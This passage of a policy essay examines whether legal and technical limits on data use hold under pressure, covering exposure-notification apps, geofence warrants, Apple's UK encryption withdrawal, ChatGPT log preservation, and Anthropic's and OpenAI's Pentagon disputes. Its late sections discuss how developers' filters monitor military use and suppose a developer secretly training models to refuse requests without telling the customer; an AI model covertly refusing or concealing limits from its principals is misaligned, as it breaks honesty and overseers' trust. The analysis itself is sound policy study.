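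A government can escape a statute, as the sceptics say, but this takes time and is usually visible. In Singapore, ministers had to defend their new rule in parliament, and in the tax cases the government has been in court for more than a year. A statute gives the least protection when the legislature agrees with the government, as Congress did in 1942.

### What evidence would settle it

Australia would be a good place to test whether a legal ban prevents misuse, because its states ran similar check-in systems under different rules. Researchers would need each state's record of police requests, including refused ones, and the date of any ban. If requests fell sharply after a ban but continued elsewhere, the law probably prevented some misuse. If police kept asking and health officials kept refusing, the prevention would be partly due to those officials. Researchers should use access logs,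 since Western Australia's government missed one of the three times its police obtained data.

For TraceTogether, an outside auditor could check that no copies remain on servers or in backups. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit after the government announced the deletion. In the tax case, the most useful evidence is probably ICE's record of what it did with the 47,289 addresses before the Massachusetts order. If ICE had already used most of them, the order came too late for most of the people it was meant to protect.

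Finding out how often governments repeal these protections would take a longer study, one that followed confidentiality laws and plain promises from the start and counted the later exceptions to each. Congress has loosened even section 6103, the tax confidentiality law, under pressure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added a temporary exception for terrorism investigations, and in 2008 it made that exception permanent.

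## Do technical limits survive pressure from courts, states and their own makers?

Police in Mainz obtained the Luca app's check-in records, despite a federal ban, because a health office could retrieve them. Supporters of technical limits see this as their best argument, since police cannot obtain data that nobody holds. Sceptics reply that every such limit depends on software, which a court or ministry can order engineers to rewrite, or which their employer may decide to change without any order.

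In four relevant cases since 2020, the outcome depended on who held the data, who held the keys to it and who could change the software.

### Exposure notification

In April 2020 Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, announced a joint system for warning people who had been near someone with Covid. Each phone chose a random key every day and used it to generate 144 identifiers, one for every ten minutes. It broadcast the current identifier over Bluetooth and stored those it received from other phones for 14 days. A user who tested positive could agree to upload their recent daily keys. Every other phone downloaded those keys, regenerated the identifiers from them, and checked for matches among those it had stored. The health authority's server therefore held infected users' keys but no record of whom they had met.

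Several governments wanted that record to help them study how the virus spread. To build it, they needed apps that collected contacts centrally, but iPhones largely stopped ordinary apps from broadcasting over Bluetooth in the background. Apple and Google made an exception only for apps that used their system. France asked Apple to lift the restriction, without success. Britain tested a central system on the Isle of Wight and abandoned it in June 2020, after finding that it detected 75% of Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. France launched a central app anyway, which alerted 14 people in its first three weeks. Singapore's TraceTogether, also a central system, had tokens that worked without a phone. Governments could therefore still build central records, but it was hard to do so with the phones people already owned.

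A second dispute came in April 2021. The app for England and Wales also let people scan a poster when they entered a pub or shop, and it kept the list of visits on the phone. The government planned an update that would ask users who tested positive to upload the list, so that it could warn others who had been to the same places. Apple and Google refused to distribute the update because they banned apps that used their system from collecting location data, so users kept the old version. Scotland avoided the problem by using a separate app for check-ins.

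Two unelected companies stopped an elected government from releasing the update, although it had a reasonable public health purpose and users would have had to agree to the upload. The system had moved control from states to these companies, which could also change the system themselves. In June 2021, Google automatically installed Massachusetts's exposure notification app on many residents' Android phones, to their surprise, though Google said the app did nothing until a user switched it on.

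### Google's location history

For years Google's servers stored the movements of users who had turned on Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Police realised they could use these records to find suspects they could not name. To do so, they use geofence warrants, which specify an area and a time and demand data on every phone that was there. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020.

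One such search led the police to Okello Chatrie. In May 2019 a man who had apparently been talking on a phone robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The official summary of the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the search. Google first supplied anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The police narrowed the list, and Google gave them two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside that radius. The police then narrowed the list again, and Google identified three users, including Chatrie.

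The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google store the data. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3, as Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* reports. The court held that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the police needed a valid warrant. The lower courts must still decide whether this warrant was valid, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains. Chatrie may gain nothing from their decision, because the trial judge had already found the warrant unconstitutional but allowed the evidence on the ground that the police had acted in good faith.

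By the time of the ruling, Google no longer had such a database to search. In December 2023 it had announced that it would move users' location history to their phones and encrypt any backup so that Google could not read it. The privacy site I Am Not the Product reports that Google stopped responding to geofence warrants in 2025. Police with a warrant can still search a suspect's phone, but they can no longer use Google's location history to identify suspects.

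The technical change protected Google's users more than the ruling did, because the ruling leaves open the possibility of valid geofence warrants. But the change covers only one of Google's datasets, while the ruling applies to every company. According to I Am Not the Product, Microsoft, Yahoo, Uber and Snap were still storing location data on their servers. Google also keeps many users' search histories, and police can ask it who searched for a particular address, as Denver's police did after a fatal arson in 2020.

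Google told its users about the move and gave them time to choose what to keep. It also had its own reasons for the change, which spared it thousands of warrants a year. No court or government has tried to make it bring the data back, so nobody knows how well this limit would withstand pressure.

### Apple's UK encryption withdrawal

Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's online storage service iCloud, keeps the encryption keys to most of a user's stored data on the user's own devices. Under the standard setting, Apple holds the keys to backups, photos and notes, and can give this data to police who have a warrant.

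In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had sent Apple a technical capability notice. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may not reveal the notice without the government's permission.

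Two weeks after the report, Apple withdrew the feature from the UK, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Encrypted iCloud Security Feature in UK Amid Government Backdoor Demands* (2025). Apple told customers that new users could no longer choose end-to-end encryption for ten categories of data, including backups and photos. Another 15 categories, such as passwords and health data, remained end-to-end encrypted by default, as did iMessage.

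Apple could not turn the setting off for people who already used it. It said it would give them a period to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. As of 21 November 2026, it had still not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). These users still have the encryption after 21 months of pressure, but only because Apple has not yet made them choose between it and their accounts.

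The government's first notice reportedly covered users worldwide. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the *Financial Times* then reported a second notice, aimed only at "British users". The government reportedly issued it in September, about seven months after Apple had withdrawn the feature. This suggests that the withdrawal alone had not satisfied the government, perhaps because existing users still had the encryption.

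Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers. Its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), record that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a "change of circumstances" and that Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal ruled that confirming the notice would not damage national security, and confirmed it. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the contents remain secret. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

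Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key. That may well be true, but the result is similar for new British customers, because Apple can read their backups and hand them over. The important differences are that users elsewhere kept their protection and British users could see what they had lost. SecurityWeek reported that anyone in the UK who tried to turn the feature on saw a message saying Apple could no longer offer it, but the message did not mention the notice.

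The government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given police for years. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that such decisions must be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The same complaint would apply to the exposure notification dispute, which the companies won.

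### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

OpenAI promised ChatGPT users that it would permanently remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. The *New York Times*, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, suspected that deleted chats contained evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep them. Willison (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered temporary chats and the outputs of many paying business customers.

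According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary customers of OpenAI's programming interface. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt although OpenAI stored their chats, and the judge confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers.

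OpenAI objected, but a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, under a deal described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to preserve older data from outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as well as future outputs from certain agreed accounts. In October 2025 it said that only a small legal and security team could see what it had kept.

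The news organisations also asked for 120 million ordinary chats, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' articles. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even chats unrelated to the articles could help show whether OpenAI's use of those articles was fair. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

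The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Its 20 million chats were at most about one in a thousand of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. Because OpenAI keeps these chats anyway, a court could have demanded a sample even without the preservation order. Removing names gives incomplete protection, because people often describe their lives in enough detail to be recognised.

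In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. They say OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use before they sued, Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. If so, even a court that had spent months on the question did not know what the company held. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the main case was awaiting a ruling in early November.

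OpenAI publicly explained the preservation order about three weeks after Wang issued it. Users who missed the announcement had no obvious way to notice the order, because a deleted chat still disappeared from their account immediately.

### Who held the data, and who could change the software

One hypothesis is that technical limits hold where nobody keeps usable data, and fail where the operator keeps data or can withdraw the feature. The table divides the cases by user group because results differed between groups in the same case. Every company named in the table could change the software.

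| Users | Who held readable data or the keys | Did the limit hold? | Could users see a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure notification (Apple and Google) | Users' phones | Yes | The blocked update never reached them, but the press reported it |
| Google location history, before the move | Google | No, police obtained data with warrants | Usually not when police searched the data |
| Google location history, after the move | Users' phones | Yes, but no one is known to have tried to reverse it | Yes, Google announced the move |
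| New UK iCloud users (Apple) | Apple | No | Yes, but not the reason |
| UK users who already had the stronger encryption (Apple) | Users' devices | So far | Yes, Apple warned them |
| ChatGPT consumers (OpenAI) | OpenAI | No | Only through announcements and news |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Yes, because the order excluded them | No change to see |
| Zero data retention (OpenAI) | Nobody, after the reply | Yes | No change to see |

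The first half of the hypothesis fits every row, but this is trivial where no data exist. A harder test is whether someone powerful can make a company start collecting data or stop deleting it. Someone tried this in three of the cases. OpenAI only had to suspend a deletion routine, and the court quickly made it do so. Apple would have had to redesign its encryption, and withdrew it from new users instead. The British health department failed to get its app update because it relied on the companies' permission and did not try to compel them by law.

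A technical limit can hold even when its maker is able to remove it. Apple and Google could have withdrawn exposure notification at any time, and Google could move location history back to its servers, yet both limits held. The power to change the software is dangerous only if the company wants to use it or someone else can force it to. Storing data doesn't guarantee that a promise will fail either, as ChatGPT Enterprise shows, but it leaves users dependent on a judge's decision.

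An older case refutes any version of the hypothesis that considers only who keeps the data. EncroChat sold encrypted phones, many of them to criminals, and could not read its customers' messages. In 2020 French police got into its servers and sent the phones malicious software disguised as an update. They collected messages for more than two months before the company warned its users. A better hypothesis is that a limit holds while nobody else has usable data and no one who wants the data can control the updates.

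A clear counterexample to that version would be a state that read the stored data of Apple's remaining UK users without their keys, without a change to the software and without their agreement to switch off the encryption. A company that kept readable data and for years defeated every order from a court with power over it would count against the other half. The most worrying case would be hard to find, because British law forbids a company to reveal a technical capability notice. If another company had quietly weakened its encryption instead of withdrawing it, its users might still believe that the limit was in place.

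## Can a developer hold a limit against a military customer?

The British government put pressure on Apple through a secret legal notice, while the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had power over Anthropic as a customer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The department turned to other suppliers and also declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

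These limits are promises about capabilities. They are especially hard to keep when the customer is the developer's own government and does much of the work in secret.

### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side disputed. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its ordinary usage policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a human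 decision.

The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets a government customer use an AI system for anything the law permits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include such language in every AI contract.

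Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that legislators had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats conflicted, because the second implied that the government needed a company the first would label too dangerous to use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" agree.

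The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here".

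### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
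| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington, DC |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The judges upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned of hidden "backdoors". The government later backed away from that claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

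The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled on the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

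The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, whereas the majority thought it was responding to the rejected contract term. Michael's memo supports both readings. He wrote that the risk had risen when Anthropic insisted on its terms, but also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

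On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. A victory might come too late to restore Anthropic's position. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

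### The case for the Pentagon

Unlike a company's managers, a president answers to voters and Congress for how the country fights. The appeals court majority accepted that military AI carries risks in both directions, but wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance them (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On this view, Anthropic may lobby for a law against AI surveillance but may not use its contracts to impose a ban that Congress has not passed.

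An officer who plans an operation with Claude also needs to know that Claude will work. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Even if Anthropic agreed every time, a commander might have to ask it for permission during a battle.

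After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in the operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not change a model already on the Pentagon's systems. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the hearing, Katsas said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon could keep an old model to avoid Anthropic's influence, but it would soon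 have a worse model than its adversaries, and upgrading would mean accepting whatever Anthropic had trained into the new one.

The Pentagon tests each version of a model before using it. But tests cannot prove that the model will never refuse a request, so the Pentagon has the same problem as an outsider trying to check a developer's promise.

The argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another developer, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because every developer trains its models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. A developer that signs an all-lawful-uses clause can still train its next model to refuse certain requests, and may do so without telling the customer.

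The remaining issue is trust. Writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A company that openly rejects a term has at least given its customer a specific reason to expect trouble.

### The case for Anthropic

Sabotage normally depends on the victim not knowing about it, but Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, and the Pentagon knew about them when it bought Claude. Henderson thought "sabotage" and the other verbs in the 2018 act pointed to deceptive and subversive conduct, and that the act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of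 its ruling, while Congress's statements suggest it had narrower threats in mind.

Anthropic's two limits have different justifications. The limit on autonomous warfare resembles a manufacturer's warning, since Amodei was saying that Claude was not safe for that use. The people who built Claude have some authority on that question. The surveillance limit depends more on a policy judgment, so the Pentagon's democratic argument is stronger there. But mass surveillance could also help a government weaken its opponents, so that government's own approval is a poor safeguard.

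The most serious objection to the designations is that they make it much more expensive for a supplier to refuse the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had simply ended its agreement with Anthropic, the company would have lost up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. In the first section's model, G is what someone gains by breaking a promise they made. The threat of designation greatly increases G, because a supplier that gives in also avoids the punishment.

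Lin's ruling removed the widest measures, so the actual loss should be smaller. Even so, more than a hundred corporate customers had asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them, and few suppliers could afford a court case to find out. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

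As a safeguard, the 2018 act requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" before excluding a supplier. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the delay and expense of examining each use of Claude. Lin had found nothing in the record of her own case to show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The requirement will protect few suppliers if convenience is enough to satisfy it.

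### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from it and lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI said its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's, and that the Pentagon should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

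The main clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic rejected. The clauses that follow are exceptions, which limit the Pentagon further only if they forbid uses that the law allows. Several of them mostly restate the Pentagon's existing duties.

The weapons clause is one of these. It bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. If no rule requires human control, the clause does not forbid the use. The Pentagon also writes its own policy, so it might be able to narrow the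 limit without asking OpenAI.

OpenAI relies more on its cloud-only condition. It does not supply models for edge devices, which are computers in the field, including those on board a weapon. A drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link could not depend on a model in a distant data centre. But a weapon with a reliable connection could, in principle, take instructions from the cloud. The condition also does not stop the Pentagon from using the model to draw up target lists for a human to approve, and none of the published terms forbids this.

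The original surveillance clause was weak because it banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. That left room for monitoring with some constraints, and for the use of data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to search that data for information about Americans.

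On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon improved the language of their contract. The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. Here the contract appears to forbid something the Pentagon considers lawful. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

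The word "intentionally" still leaves a gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to use a broker's location data to identify everyone who has been near a foreign suspect. The results would include Americans, but the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only the foreigner. Amodei had warned of this kind of case, writing that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the clause may not protect a student on a visa or an immigrant without legal status.

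The new language also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that the clause permits any surveillance the law permits. A court might well reject that reading, because it would make the second sentence, which specifically covers purchased data, almost pointless. But the work is classified, so the dispute might never reach a court.

### Did OpenAI freeze the law?

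OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to the present standards even if it or Congress later relaxed them. This would be valuable because the Pentagon could no longer loosen the limits by changing its own rules.

The published extracts give this claim little support. They cite only Directive 3000.09 by the date of a particular version, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The clause about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of their names, and Congress has amended both many times. "Applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when somebody uses the system.

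OpenAI may have clearer wording in an unpublished part of the contract. If not, the parties could remove most of the doubt by agreeing in one sentence that every reference to a law or policy means the version in force at signing, and that later changes can only add restrictions.

### Filters, cleared staff and the right to leave

OpenAI runs the filters around its models and says it keeps "full discretion" over them. It can update these filters, and it uses them to verify that the Pentagon respects the limits. It also has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working on the project. OpenAI's contractual limits on weapons are weaker than Anthropic's, but it has a much better chance of noticing a breach, because Anthropic had nothing comparable for its military models.

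A filter still cannot detect the purpose of an ordinary request, such as one to summarize 200 phone calls. Staff with security clearances could ask whose calls these were, but the staff work on the customer's terms and need its permission to stay. They cannot tell the public what they learn, and may be unable to tell managers at OpenAI who lack the same clearance.

The extracts do not cover what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the filters, and the Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses. The appeals court's reasoning makes OpenAI's position less secure than it was in February, because the majority treated a supplier's power to restrict a product's function as a possible security risk, whatever the motive. OpenAI has more of that power than Anthropic did, because it can change its filters while the military is using the system.

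The government has also tried to limit such changes. According to Constantin, Trump issued a memo in June barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless they have prior approval. If the memo applies to classifiers, OpenAI might need the Pentagon's consent to tighten the filters it uses to monitor how the Pentagon uses its models.

The last protection is termination, which OpenAI says it could use if the government broke the contract's terms. OpenAI would first have to discover the breach, then accept losing the business and perhaps receiving a designation like Anthropic's. Many federal contracts require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, and OpenAI has not said whether this one does. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests the government might also try to compel a supplier to stay. Even a successful termination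 would not help people the military had already watched or attacked.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. His January order required all-lawful-uses language in every AI contract, so any developer that has signed one since has presumably accepted that language. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI developer. Without the text of the other contracts, outsiders can't tell whether they contain exceptions like OpenAI's.

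The terms other suppliers accept matter as much as Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic kept its promise in that it did not sign, but its limits no longer constrain the Pentagon's work with other suppliers. For an American worried about surveillance, it makes no difference which company's model processes the data. Anthropic cited the same collective-action problem when it dropped its promise to pause, but this time it held its position.

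A law could bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Human control of weapons depends mainly on a Pentagon directive, which officials can revise without Congress. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European developer that wanted to refuse a military use would have to rely on its contract.

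### What a vendor can see

All these limits depend on somebody noticing a breach, and Anthropic probably would not have noticed one. Lin recorded that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The military version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

The war on Iran showed how little a developer may know about a military customer's use of its model. The war began on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban, while the Pentagon was still using Claude during a six-month phase-out. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. He said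 a human makes the final decision.

That statement describes how the process is supposed to work, and Amodei had no independent way to check it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers were presumably working in parallel, so each may have had much longer to decide. But if an officer approves a machine's suggestion after a few seconds, the human decision may be only a formality. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare depended on whether officers were actually making the decisions, which Anthropic could not observe. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike.

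Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military was different. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. That August the *Guardian*, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a new review. In September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and it cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

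Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data. It had used its own business records, such as accounts and staff messages, and credited the *Guardian* with information it could not have obtained itself. The business records had also been available during the earlier review, but Microsoft did not know what to look for until journalists told it.

| | Anthropic and the Pentagon | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
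|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system ran | On systems that Anthropic could not access | In the cloud, with OpenAI's filters | In Microsoft's cloud |
| What the supplier could see | No prompts or risk scores | Whatever its filters and cleared staff noticed | Its own business records |
| Could it cut off the service? | Not once it had delivered a model | Technically yes | Yes, and it did |
| What led to action | Nothing, because Anthropic reported no breach | No publicly known breach | A press investigation |

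Microsoft's limit held only in part. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israel was also an easier customer to refuse than the Pentagon would be, because it could not ban American companies from dealing with Microsoft or order Microsoft to continue the service. The US government could do both to a company that cut off the Pentagon. That company would probably also have no press report to rely on, since an American who leaks classified information risks prison.

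A developer could instead ask for its filters to send warnings about possible breaches to the Pentagon's inspector general, or to the congressional committees that already handle classified material. Neither would have to reveal an operation to the public. The developer would have no veto over a commander, which would answer the Pentagon's complaint about companies controlling military decisions. But the inspector general and the committees would still depend on filters that cannot always recognise what the AI is being used for, and on officials who may not want them to investigate.

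## Do companies change their terms quietly, and do disclosure rules stop them?

The public cannot see how the Pentagon uses a developer's model, but anyone can compare the developer's published terms with last year's. If function creep depends on people not noticing, that comparison should be an easy defence. Companies would hesitate to weaken a promise in front of customers and journalists, and laws that made them publish each change would slow function creep. Sceptics expect disclosure to help much less, because they think most companies can announce a weaker promise, put up with a few days of criticism and carry on.

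In the first section's model, publicity raises p, the chance of exposure, but this has little effect if L + R, the penalty plus the lost trust, is small. So it matters how often companies make quiet revisions (changes that the people relying on a promise are unlikely to notice) and how much those companies lose when somebody notices.

### Thousands of small edits

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, recovered 74 versions of AI developers' privacy policies from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They studied 11 companies, but the versions come from nine, because Google's and Meta's main policies cover much more than AI. A program compared each version with the next. It paired each old sentence that had no exact match with the most similar new one, then recorded a modification if their similarity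 score was above 0.5 and a deletion if not. It counted any new sentences left over as additions. Two researchers then sorted the edits by subject and agreed on 92.8% of them.

The revisions contained 3,463 edits in total, about 53 each, and most were additions. OpenAI alone published 22 versions, roughly one every two and a half months. To keep up, a user would have had to check dozens of sentences after each revision, in policies that averaged 3,346 words across the nine companies. About three-quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes".

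Many edits coincided with product launches. Mistral, a French developer, had said that it did not collect private or customer data, but when it launched products in December 2023, it replaced that statement with a description of its data collection. Other edits followed regulators' actions, usually after a delay. A month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI added an explanation of its legal basis for using personal data. Tao and colleagues treat these links in timing as correlations, which is sensible because a company that revises its policy every ten weeks will often do so near a launch by chance.

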